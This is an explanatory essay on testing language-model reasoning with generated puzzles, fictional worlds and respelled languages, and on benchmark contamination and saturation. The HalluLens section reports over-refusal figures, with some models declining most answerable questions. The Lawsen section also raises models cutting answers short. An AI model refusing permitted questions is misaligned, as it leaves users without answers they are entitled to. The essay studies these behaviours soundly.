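Accuracy collapsed at very different solution lengths depending on the puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly every five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. But in River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings, it usually went wrong around the fourth. Supplying the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

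### What a falling curve measures

To move the largest disk in Tower of Hanoi, a player has to move all the smaller ones to the spare peg first and then back on top of it afterwards. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, and a single wrong move fails the whole attempt.

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability 99.9%, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the 1,023-move solution to a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without error is 0.999^1023, or about 36%. Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success, so the same model would solve 60% of nine-disk puzzles, 13% of eleven-disk puzzles and 2% of twelve-disk puzzles. Plotted against the number of disks, the success rate appears to collapse, even though the model's accuracy on each move stays the same.

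This makes it hard to treat the shape of the curve as evidence about reasoning. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that accuracy should decline gradually in a model with genuine algorithmic reasoning, and that an abrupt fall points to brittle rules of thumb. But the paper also gives this same formula for Tower of Hanoi, which implies that accuracy will fall abruptly even in a model that follows the correct algorithm with rare slips.

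But a constant error rate does not fit Apple's results either. At a constant rate, a model that solves 97% of five-disk towers gets about 99.9% of moves right and should solve 77% of eight-disk towers, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost none. Its mistakes became more frequent as the tower grew, and sometimes came earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation. They assume that small errors in a model's attention (the mechanism that picks out the relevant parts of the text) build up over a long task, and that the answer goes wrong when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters: a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it reduces to

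accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (r × c²)),

where c is the length of the task. The last column of the table uses r = 0.0001, a value chosen only to show the shape of the curve.

| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 14% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 1% |

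To test the formula on Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli always used ten disks and asked for only the first c moves. They labelled the disks at random, so that a memorised solution would not help, and gave the models a rule for which disk to move at each step. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary. The last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. The models no longer had to plan, but accuracy still fell as c grew, roughly along the predicted curve. Raju and Netrapalli infer that the collapse comes from accumulated small errors and not from a failure of reasoning.

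A good fit doesn't prove that the errors arise in the way they suppose, and the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition. But the experiment does show that a model can collapse on this puzzle even when there is no planning to do. So for Tower of Hanoi, the curve mostly measures how long a model can go without making a mistake. That matters to someone who needs a thousand correct lines in a row, but it isn't the same as the ability to solve harder problems.

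Evaluators can separate the effect of tower height from that of answer length by holding answer length fixed. For instance, they could start towers of different heights exactly 20 moves from the goal. If accuracy still fell as the towers grew, answer length could not be the reason.

### Running out of room, or stopping early

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment largely written by Claude Opus, raised the related problem of output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit fits the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk tower but not the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk tower. Shojaee and colleagues dropped towers of more than 12 disks from their revised paper.

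Output limits can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the answer needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before they reached those limits. Lawsen suggests that the models cut their answers short on purpose, and cites an output in which the model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Some models probably did this, but stopping early would leave a list of correct moves, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move in an eight-disk tower typically came around move 40 of 255.

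Lawsen also had several models write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken over 300,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are standard and probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. The same objection applies to their own test, because the method for solving the puzzle is just as well known as the program. Both tests measure whether a model can handle a familiar procedure, either by carrying it out or by writing it as code. Testing whether a model can find a method for itself would require a less familiar puzzle.

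### River Crossing without a solution

The worse mistake was in River Crossing. Under these rules, a three-person boat can take at most five pairs across. "The Illusion of Thinking" included puzzles with six or more pairs and counted every attempt at them as a failure, so even a model that correctly answered that the puzzle was impossible would have scored zero.

A solvability check would have caught this in less than a second. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, which makes 2^13 = 8,192 possible positions. A program lists every safe position that one crossing can reach from the opening position, does the same from each of those, and continues until it finds no new ones. If the goal isn't on the list, the puzzle has no solution.

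In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues use at most five pairs. They explain that with six or more pairs the boat needs to hold four people, which "fundamentally changes the problem structure". They thus indirectly acknowledge that the old items with six or more pairs were impossible. They maintain that their findings stand, because most models already failed with three pairs.

That defence depends on which models are tested. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles and ten attempts at each. The model had little trouble when the boat held two, and it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four. The failure at three pairs therefore looks like a weakness specific to the models Apple tested.

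The hardest puzzles had four or five actor-agent pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly, so no actor ever leaves their agent and 100 pairs cross in 197 trips. A boat for three can't hold two pairs, so the player has to split pairs up without leaving any actor with the wrong agent. The number of pairs, which was supposed to set the difficulty, is therefore a poor measure of it.

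Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had the model solve Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. It still failed at about eight disks and above, which they take as evidence of a limitation beyond output length. Their design rules out the output limit as the cause, but accumulated errors could still explain the failures, because solving eight disks still required the model to get all 255 moves right.

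### The better evidence: Checker Jumping

The best evidence in Apple's study that the models were weak at planning comes from Checker Jumping. With four checkers of each colour, the solution takes only 24 moves, so a model that gets 99.9% of moves right should succeed 98% of the time. But the models' accuracy collapsed at about this size, so solution length is a poor explanation for their failures. The puzzle requires looking ahead, because checkers can't move backwards and a wrong choice early on can leave the board stuck.

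Another criticism was that supplying the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi hadn't helped because the models already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues therefore returned to Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and supplied an algorithm for it. They again saw no real improvement, and they conclude that reasoning models have trouble carrying out prescribed steps.

However, the algorithm they supplied has the model try every legal move in turn and back up at dead ends. The model still has to search, and the search can take far more than 24 steps. Raju and Netrapalli's rule for Tower of Hanoi is a fairer test of the claim because it specifies every move.

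Blocks World had a milder fault. According to Lawsen, the original prompt called for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a merely valid one, although the simulator accepted any valid solution. The revised paper drops the word "minimum" from the prompt.

### Newer models on the same kind of puzzle

Models have improved since then, but their accuracy still collapses on harder puzzles. Utsho and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine adjustable puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. They report high accuracy on small puzzles and abrupt drops, often of more than 50%, beyond a threshold that differs from puzzle to puzzle. Newer versions of both models have since come out, so the thresholds will have moved.

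Apple's observation that models think less as puzzles get harder does not seem to hold in general. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed at Blocks World, and that their thinking grows in proportion to the complexity of the plan. *TuringSpace* (November 2026) compared ten models on 125 generated visual tasks modelled on CAPTCHAs. The stronger models spent relatively more of their thinking on the hardest tasks, while the weaker ones thought almost as long about easy tasks as about hard ones. More thinking helped only some models.

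### BeyondBench

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, turned this approach into a large benchmark with a solvability check built in. It has 44 tasks at three levels:

- 29 easy tasks, such as sorting, counting and finding a median
- 5 medium tasks in 49 variations, which involve continuing number sequences
- 10 hard tasks in 68 variations, including Sudoku, graph colouring and Tower of Hanoi

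The total of 117 variations covers only the medium and hard levels.

For easy tasks the program computes the answer directly. For puzzles such as Sudoku it runs a constraint solver, which searches for every arrangement that satisfies the rules. The program discards the item if the solver finds no solution, and accepts any of the solutions as correct if it finds several. For example, there are exactly two ways to place four queens on a 4 × 4 chessboard so that none attacks another, with the queens in rows 2, 4, 1, 3 or 3, 1, 4, 2 of successive columns. If the answer key contained only one of these, a model that found the other would be marked wrong.

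BeyondBench also estimates each answer's length in advance and shrinks any puzzle that would use more than 85% of a model's output limit. This prevents the problem Lawsen described, but an eight-disk tower still needs 255 correct moves, so the effects of length and difficulty are still hard to separate. The rule can also give models with different limits puzzles of different sizes, which makes their scores harder to compare.

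The label "hard" can also mislead. Srivastava and colleagues describe these tasks as NP-complete, a class of problems with no known method that stays fast as the problems grow. Tower of Hanoi is not in this class, since a simple rule gives every move. Even NP-complete problems can be easy when they are small. The logic formulas in BeyondBench have three to eight true-or-false variables, so there are at most 256 combinations to try.

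Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models, 85 of them open. The table shows some of the results in per cent.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with tools | 97.3 | 81.7 | 71.7 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5, without tools | 88.4 | 61.6 | 50.3 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5-nano, with tools | 96.1 | 80.1 | 69.8 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5-nano, without tools | 58.3 | 33.6 | 22.3 | 38.1 |
| o3 | 97.3 | 82.3 | 61.8 | 80.4 |
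| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.3 | 75.3 | 59.4 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.8 | 46.5 | 27.2 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.2 | 19.9 | 14.5 | 28.2 |

Most open models could solve towers of three to five disks but none of six or more, and accuracy on Sudoku fell from 80–90% on 4 × 4 grids to under 10% on 9 × 9. But as in River Crossing, larger puzzles were not always harder. In cryptarithmetic, where letters stand for digits in a sum, the accuracy of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer, possibly because longer words give the solver more clues.

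Srivastava and colleagues also point out that models scoring over 90% on GSM8K score only about 50% on their generated tasks, and take this as a sign that fixed benchmarks overestimate reasoning. But puzzles like Sudoku are a different kind of task from GSM8K's school arithmetic problems. GSM1k was a fairer comparison because it used new problems of the same kind, and the leading models of 2024 scored little or no lower on it than on GSM8K.

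### Whether to allow code

Tools changed the results more than anything else. Letting the models run code, use a calculator and search the web raised GPT-5's overall score by 17 points and GPT-5-nano's by 44, which brought the smallest GPT-5 model almost level with the largest. Running code helped most, and web search added only 0.3 points on average. Oddly, GPT-5-nano scored 48.7% on the hard tasks with code alone and 69.8% with the full set of tools, although a program can do anything a calculator can.

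The main leaderboard lists the GPT-5 models with tools. Srivastava and colleagues highlight GPT-5's 12-point lead on the hard tasks over GPT-OSS-120B, the best open model, and suggest that internal tool use may explain it. Without tools, GPT-5 trails by nine points. Evaluators can therefore get either ranking unless they decide in advance whether to allow code and apply that decision to every model.

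Whether a test should allow tools depends on what the score is for. Shojaee and colleagues banned them because they wanted to study reasoning, and they compare this to a mathematics exam without software. The ban is reasonable for that purpose. But a company that gives its model a programming environment learns little from a test without one, especially on puzzles that a ten-line program can solve.

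### From puzzles to other work

Shojaee and colleagues argue that a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps can hardly be trusted to write complex code or coordinate several tools. BeyondBench gives this some support, since weak models were also bad at using tools. Qwen2.5-3B used them successfully 41% of the time, compared with 94% for GPT-5. Yet GPT-5-nano did badly on the puzzles without tools and very well with them, so a model that can't work through a puzzle itself may still be able to write a program that solves it.

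Most work also allows mistakes to be corrected. A model repairing software can run the tests, find the error and try again, but in these puzzles one illegal move in the final answer makes the whole answer wrong. The formula that gives 36% for a ten-disk tower would badly underestimate the success rate of a model that corrects most of its mistakes. It is more accurate for jobs where nobody checks the result, such as copying out a thousand account numbers. Puzzles also come with complete rules and a clearly defined goal, which customers' requests rarely have.

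Utsho and colleagues found that gains in one family of puzzles did not generalise even to other puzzles. In BeyondBench, the version of Qwen2.5-72B with extra training in mathematics scored 48.5%, five points lower than the general version. A high score on Sudoku is therefore weak evidence that a model will plan delivery routes well. A company that needs delivery routes would do better to test models on generated routing problems and check the answers with a solver.

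## Whether generated tests stay unseen: fresh seeds and single-use tests

Evaluators usually publish a puzzle generator's code so that others can check the items and rerun the test. If the seeds are public too, a developer can generate the exact test items and their answers. Fresh seeds prevent that, but the developer can still train a model on other items from the same generator.

### Published and withheld seeds: PARAMETR-Bench

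In 2026 an independent researcher with a background in particle physics released PARAMETR-Bench, a generator of physics tasks with a planned experiment on leaks. Each task gives the model simulated measurements as images, tables and text files. The model has up to ten turns to write and run programs that work out physical quantities from these measurements, without internet access.

Tasks with this many steps need a list of scoring criteria, and the criteria have to change with the data. PARAMETR-Bench fills them in from the same hidden values it used to make the files. In one item, a galaxy has a redshift (a measure of how fast it is receding) of 0.02978, and the criterion accepts any answer between 0.02928 and 0.03028. A second language model then marks each criterion as passed or failed. The criteria always match the data, but a mistake in the generator would affect the criteria of every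 item.

For the leak experiment, the researcher published four seeds and the files they produce, and withheld four other seeds. The researcher hoped that developers' web crawlers would pick up the published material. The generator and difficulty are the same for both sets. If a later model does clearly better on the published seeds, it has probably memorised their files.

The study has no results on leakage yet. The researcher ran four models in May 2026 as a baseline and plans to repeat the comparison about a year later, when newer models are available.

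It is also a small pilot, with only 16 items per set (four tasks with four seeds each). Each run involves about 1,900 criteria, but many of them belong to the same item, and one early mistake can fail a whole series. If scores on different versions of a task vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two sets of 16 items has a standard error of 20 × √(2/16), or about 7 points. A leak would then have to raise the score by about 14 points to be distinguishable from chance. In a trial with a single seed, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74% with ten turns and 65% with fifteen, which also suggests a lot of noise.

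If scores on the two sets are equal, the result will also be hard to interpret. Outsiders can't tell whether the published files were in a model's training data. Even if they were, a few copies may not be enough to raise its score, since the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained needed around a hundred copies of a test before their answers improved.

### Training on the generator

If a later model scores 85% on both the published and the withheld seeds, it has probably not memorised the published items. But it may have practised on thousands of other items from the same generator, which would raise both scores equally. Equal scores do not show that the type of task is new to the model.

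Reasoning Gym is a library of more than 100 generators built for training as well as testing. When a model trains on generated items, it attempts an item, a program checks the answer, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to spell words backwards and tested it on 500 items kept out of the training data. The model learned the task, but the test items came from the same generator as the training items. Comparing results on old and new seeds would probably have revealed nothing suspicious, even though the model had practised this exact task.

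Generated items can repeat when they are drawn from a small set. One of Stojanovski and colleagues' training runs started with three-letter words, and English has only about a thousand of those. They therefore overstate their case, even for individual items, when they argue that their method "eliminates memorization concerns" because no two generated items are identical.

They also tested whether practice on some tasks helps with others. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-3B in per cent.

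| Training tasks | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | An algebra task left out of training | 5.0 | 16.7 |
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Algebra | ARC (visual patterns written as text) | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Algebra, arithmetic and geometry | MATH | 48.5 | 58.2 |
| Algebra, arithmetic and geometry | GSM8K | 76.2 | 76.7 |

The gain of 9.7 points on MATH suggests that this training does more than inflate scores, because people, not the generators, wrote those problems. However, some of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format. The MATH prompts included no solved examples, while the GSM8K prompts included eight, and the model's gain on GSM8K was too small to distinguish from chance. Another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, gained only 1.1 points on MATH.

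Researchers have since built larger collections for training. *TRON* (2026) adds 520 generators of visual tasks, and *Reasoning Core* (2026) examines how to design broad collections of generated tasks as training data. So evaluators can no longer assume that puzzles like those in BeyondBench are unfamiliar to a new model.

Evaluators have to withhold whole types of task, as well as seeds, to detect practice. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents learn from experience with business tasks, warns that improvement "may reflect template reuse" if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure. It has 24 groups, each with five training tasks and five test tasks. Each training task contains some of the rules, and the test tasks combine them in new ways.

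A similar precaution would help PARAMETR-Bench. Suppose the researcher kept several more physics tasks secret, and a current model scored 60% on the published tasks and 50% on the secret ones. If a later model scored 85% on the published tasks, with old and fresh seeds alike, but only 55% on the secret ones, the 25-point gain on published tasks, compared with 5 points on secret ones, would suggest practice on the published tasks. It would not prove it, because some tasks are harder to improve on.

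### ArxivRoll: new papers, used once

Instead of relying on fresh seeds, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, generate items from fresh text. Their program, ArxivRoll, takes recent papers in eight fields from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, and cuts out passages of around 100 words. It turns them into three kinds of multiple-choice item:

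- Ordering: the program splits a passage into four parts and shuffles them, and the model picks the right order.
- Gap-filling: the program removes several sentences, and the model picks the answer that puts them back in the right places.
- Prediction: the program removes the last sentence, and the model has to tell it apart from three similar sentences from the same paper.

An ordering item might look like this:

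> A. We therefore counted them again in winter.
> B. In July the lake held about 400 perch.
> C. This time there were only 150.
> D. Some of these fish may have come from the river for the summer.

The correct order is B, D, A, C. Words like "therefore" and "this time" reveal it, so the item requires careful reading but no knowledge of fish.

Liang and colleagues borrowed the rule of single use from the one-time pad, a cipher that is secure only if nobody uses the same key twice. They keep each test set secret until they have tested the models, then publish it as expired so that others can check the results. They planned a new set every six months. After the first, 2024b, they produced 2025a and 2026a.

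Nothing enforces the rule. Inspect Evals, a public catalogue of tests for language models, lists ArxivRoll's published sets for anyone to run, and a developer could report a score on an expired set as if the set were new.

Keeping the items secret also does not prevent models from training on the papers used to make them. The first round used papers from April to September 2024, but the researchers also tested 2025 models on it, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose developers could have included those papers in their training data. This matters more here than for most tests because the correct answer to an ordering item is the original text.

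### What the rugged score measures

Liang and colleagues use their private items to estimate how much a model's scores on public tests are inflated. For one public and one private test in the same field, their "rugged score" is

2 × (public score − private score) / (public score + private score).

A model that scores 80% on the public test and 35% on the private one gets 2 × (80 − 35) / (80 + 35), or about 0.78. The full score averages this value over all such pairs and adds the same calculation for tests without a counterpart.

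The public and private tests measure different things. The public tests are mainly MMLU and MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice exams in academic subjects, while the private items are about the order of sentences. A model that has never seen either test will still have a high rugged score if it is worse at ordering sentences than at answering exam questions. GSM1k's new problems were carefully designed to be as hard as the old ones, but ArxivRoll doesn't match difficulty in this way.

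Answers in the wrong format can also raise the score. Qwen2.5-72B has the highest rugged score in the published table, 1.41, which Liang and colleagues treat as a sign of severe overestimation. But it got only 3% to 6% of the prediction items right, and guessing among four options would give 25%. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from the same family, got 34% to 39%. The test limited answers to 50 tokens and required an exact match, so the larger model probably failed to give its choices in the required format. If the model in the earlier example had scored 5% instead of 35% on the private test for this reason, its rugged score would have risen from 0.78 to 1.76 without any change in contamination.

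### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

The later rounds are smaller, with 1,107 items in 2025a and 1,121 in 2026a. Liang and colleagues also changed their main measure to "valid accuracy", which leaves out empty responses but counts badly formatted ones as wrong. They also report accuracy over all items and the share of items that received a response.

Wizwand's *Research Paper Reasoning and Comprehension*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists 38 results for the 2025 round (2025a). Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 44.3%. With this many items, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, so the model did much better than guessing but got more than half the items wrong.

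The new measure prevents technical failures from being mistaken for a lack of ability, but it can overstate the accuracy of a model that often returns nothing. If a model responds to 700 of the 1,107 items and gets 350 right, its valid accuracy is 50%, while its accuracy over all items is 32%. If it ran out of room mainly on difficult items, the 700 it answered are also easier on average than the full set. Since badly formatted answers still count as wrong, the problem with Qwen2.5-72B could happen again.

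### Whether sentence puzzles measure anything useful

Few people need a model to put shuffled sentences in order. A researcher is more likely to ask whether a paper's data support its conclusion or whether its method has a flaw, and a model can restore the order of a paragraph without detecting an unsupported conclusion or a flawed method. Some items may also be unfair, because more than one order can make sense or a sentence from elsewhere in the paper may fit just as well.

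As evidence that their scores are meaningful, Liang and colleagues compared their model rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The rank correlation was 0.76 for ordering, 0.73 for prediction and 0.61 for gap-filling, which suggests that models people prefer also tend to do better on these items. But strong models do better than weak ones on almost any test, so correlations of this size don't help much in choosing between two good models. Votes on chat answers are also weak evidence of the ability to review a paper.

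### Do private tests last longer?

If leaked answers were the main reason tests stop being useful, private tests should stay useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues examined this with 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (ICML, 2026). They define a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer distinguish the best models and their scores are close to the highest the test seems to allow.

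Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap's standard error:

saturation index = e^(−R²), where R = gap / standard error.

The index is 1 if the five best models have the same score, and it approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. With a standard error of 3.38 points, R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

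By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests, and they advise against relying on secrecy alone to keep a test useful. Templates made no significant difference either. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions to avoid contamination, had an index of 0.99, although the best models scored only about 79% on it.

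This is limited evidence against secrecy because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even a result in which none of the four was saturated would occur by chance about 7% of the time ((31/60)⁴ ≈ 0.07). The study also compares scores at a single date, so it does not show how quickly either kind of test became saturated.

The number of saturated benchmarks also depends on how the formula counts test items. To stop the largest tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root, so 500 items count as about 22. If all 500 counted, the index for MATH-500 would fall from 0.92 to 0.14, although the gap between the first and fifth models would still not be statistically significant. This choice has little effect on the order of the benchmarks, but it moves most of them to a different one of the study's five saturation levels.

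Secrecy probably still won't prevent saturation, because models can improve without seeing the answers. When GSM1k was private, the leading models scored about as well on it as on the public GSM8K. Secrecy made those high scores more believable, but evaluators who want to rank the best models still need harder items or more of them, and a generator can supply both. A company that only wants to know whether a model can do a particular job can keep using a saturated private test if the items resemble the job.

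## Invented languages and fictional facts

Even a secret test can measure knowledge when it is meant to measure reasoning. If a question asks a model to work out Welsh grammar from ten translated sentences, a model that already knows Welsh can answer without using them. Evaluators prevent this by inventing the people, places or language in the question, so the model has to find the answer in the text it receives. This goes further than changing the names in an arithmetic problem, where the answer doesn't depend on who the people are.

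### A fictional population: PhantomWiki

Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomWiki*, present a generator that builds a small world in five steps:

1. The program grows family trees by adding parents and children until it reaches the chosen number of people. It then makes any two people friends with a fixed probability.
2. It gives each person a name, a date of birth that fits the family tree, one of over 300 jobs and one of over 600 hobbies.
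3. It fills templates to write a short article about each person, with sentences like "The job of David is a farmer."
4. It builds questions from a grammar that can nest one relationship inside another, so "Who is the friend of David?" can grow into "Who is the nephew of the friend of David?"
5. It passes the facts to a program in the logic language Prolog, which finds every correct answer.

Suppose the question is "Who is the nephew of the chess player's friend?" The articles show that Ana plays chess, her friend is Boris, Boris has a sister called Carla, and Carla's sons are Dario and Emil. No article mentions a nephew. The logic program has a rule that a sibling's son is a nephew, so it returns Dario and Emil. The model has to make the same four connections from the articles.

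Because a question can have several answers, the score is the F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct (precision) with the share of the correct answers that it found (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that names only Dario has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67.

Gong and colleagues asked 500 questions about each world and compared several methods of supplying the articles. The table shows F1 scores in per cent for three of these methods.

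| Model and method | 50 people | 500 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all articles in the prompt | 50.7 | 41.0 | too long |
| GPT-4o, one search before answering | 14.1 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o, searching step by step | 38.7 | 37.4 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, all articles in the prompt | 48.4 | 26.0 | too long |
| Llama-3.3-70B, one search before answering | 20.0 | 11.5 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, searching step by step | 35.8 | 35.6 | 30.9 |

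A single search does badly because it can find Ana's article but can't determine that Carla's is also needed. Models that searched step by step did only slightly worse as the fictional world grew. Whether they searched this way or had all the articles in the prompt, models answered the simplest questions almost perfectly but did worse with each additional step a question required. As with Tower of Hanoi, small errors adding up over more steps could explain this decline. The 4,096-token limit on answers may also have hurt DeepSeek-R1-32B, which writes out long reasoning first.

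A model could not have memorised these worlds in advance, because fifty people form 1,225 pairs, which allows 2^1,225 possible sets of friendships alone. But developers can still train models on output from the public generator, which always uses the same article templates and kinship rules. Gong and colleagues call their benchmark resistant to contamination but leave testing that claim to future work.

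PhantomWiki's scores are also hard to interpret on their own. GPT-4o may get half the credit because the chains are long, or because it usually relies on background knowledge that a fictional world doesn't offer. Evaluators need to ask GPT-4o the same questions about real people to distinguish between these explanations.

### The same questions with real names: SynthWorlds

Gu, Bhat and colleagues built such a pair in *SynthWorlds* (2025). They took 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata, a public database, and used a language model to rename every person, place and organisation. The new names are consistent with one another, so if Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. All dates move by the same interval, so parents are still older than their children.

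A model then wrote about 6,300 articles using the fictional names, and a further step put the real names back. The order matters because a model writing about Austria may add facts about Vienna from its training data, which contains nothing about an invented country. Gu and colleagues also told a model that each fictional article disguised a real subject, asked it to guess the subject, and removed every article for which it guessed correctly. Two researchers checked 798 facts against the articles and found no contradictions.

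One real question asks who gave their name to the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born. The answer is George Vancouver. In the fictional version the actor is Derek Veylan, the city is Metronis and the answer is Altheon Metronis. Both questions need the same two steps, but a model may know the first answer without reading anything. Gu and colleagues define the contribution of prior knowledge as

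knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with fictional names.

They tested six models, including GPT-5-mini and Kimi-K2-Thinking. Without any articles, the models had an F1 of about 20% on the real questions and almost zero on the fictional ones, so the knowledge advantage was about 20 points. When the models could search the articles once, this advantage grew by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When they alternated between searching and reasoning, it shrank by 5.2 and 10.3 points, respectively, but did not disappear.

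The remaining advantage came mainly from the search. The search system, which itself relied on GPT-5-mini, found the right articles less often when the names were fictional. When Gu and colleagues gave the models ten articles that included all the necessary ones, the models did at least as well on the fictional questions as on the real ones. Gu and colleagues suggest that with real names, what a model remembers can interfere with what it reads.

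In a second task, the model had to get from one article to another by clicking links. Prior knowledge added 20 to 30 points when the model was shown only the links. For GPT-5-mini, showing the full articles reduced this advantage by 9.3 points. A model looking for the Brussels article, for example, reasoned that the Ghent article would probably link to Belgian pages because Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium.

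### Questions about things that do not exist

Invented facts can also test whether a model admits that it doesn't know something. The evaluator asks about an invented animal or shop without supplying any articles, and the correct response is that the model doesn't know of it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) generates such questions in two ways.

A program invents animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as the animal *Penapis lusitanica*, by recombining parts of real names and checking that the result is not in the database the parts came from. Language models make up businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. Models often recognise their own inventions, so two models propose names, a third combines them, and a web search checks that nothing by that name turns up.

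Another language model classifies each answer by whether it treats the invented thing as real. Its classifications matched those of human judges 94.8% of the time. The table shows how often some of the 13 models, all from 2024, treated invented things as real. The last column shows how often the models declined to answer Wikipedia-based questions in a separate test, although the information was probably in their training data. All figures are percentages.

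| Model | Accepted recombined names | Accepted made-up businesses, events and products | Declined answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 11.5 | 2.3 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 6.6 | 83.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5 | 13.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 18.7 | 4.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.7 | 78.0 | 7.8 |

The last column is essential because a model that never answers anything would get a perfect score on the invented names. Llama-3.1-8B comes close to this, accepting few invented things but answering only 8.7% of the Wikipedia questions correctly. GPT-4o answered 52.6% correctly but accepted invented things much more often. Caution doesn't explain all the differences, though, since Claude 3 Sonnet declined as many answerable questions as Llama-3.1-405B but accepted five times as many recombined names.

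The recombined names are probably harder because they look real. They follow the pattern of Latin species names, and there are so many obscure species that not having heard of one is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. People who ask about something nonexistent have usually misremembered a real name, and the most helpful answer then is to suggest the right one. This test can't measure whether a model does that, because its invented names don't correspond to real ones.

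### Respelling a real language: LingOly-TOO

Test items about fictional people are still written in ordinary English. Problems from linguistics olympiads, which are competitions for school pupils, use an unfamiliar language instead. In a typical problem, contestants see sentences in a language they don't know, with translations, and have to work out enough of the grammar to translate new ones. According to *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), contestants need no training in linguistics.

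Contestants in the British linguistics olympiad are unlikely to know Kabyle or Navajo, but a language model may have read some. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes the spelling in 82 of the olympiad's problems and removes the names of the languages, but keeps the grammar the same.

Random letter swaps would ruin many problems. In one Turkish problem, the ending that means "without" depends on the last vowel before it: -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. A respelling may exchange one pair of vowels for another but must not split a pair. Suppose it swaps e with o and i with u, and turns v, s, z and t into k, m, p and r. Then *evsiz* ("without a house") becomes *okmup*, and *tuzsuz* ("without salt") becomes *ripmip*. The ending is now -mup after o or u and -mip after e or i. A solver can still find the rule, but knowing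 Turkish no longer helps.

Experts wrote rules like these by hand for every problem, and a program then generated up to six respellings of each problem. Together with the originals, these make 6,995 questions, and only exact answers count as correct.

The best models scored about 59% on the originals, but no model scored more than 48% on the respelled versions. GPT-5 scored highest on the respelled versions, but got only 29% when Khouja and colleagues counted its worst result across the versions of each question. They take this as a sign that its reasoning is brittle, but occasional mistakes lower this kind of score sharply. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each of six versions right would get all six right only 53% of the time.

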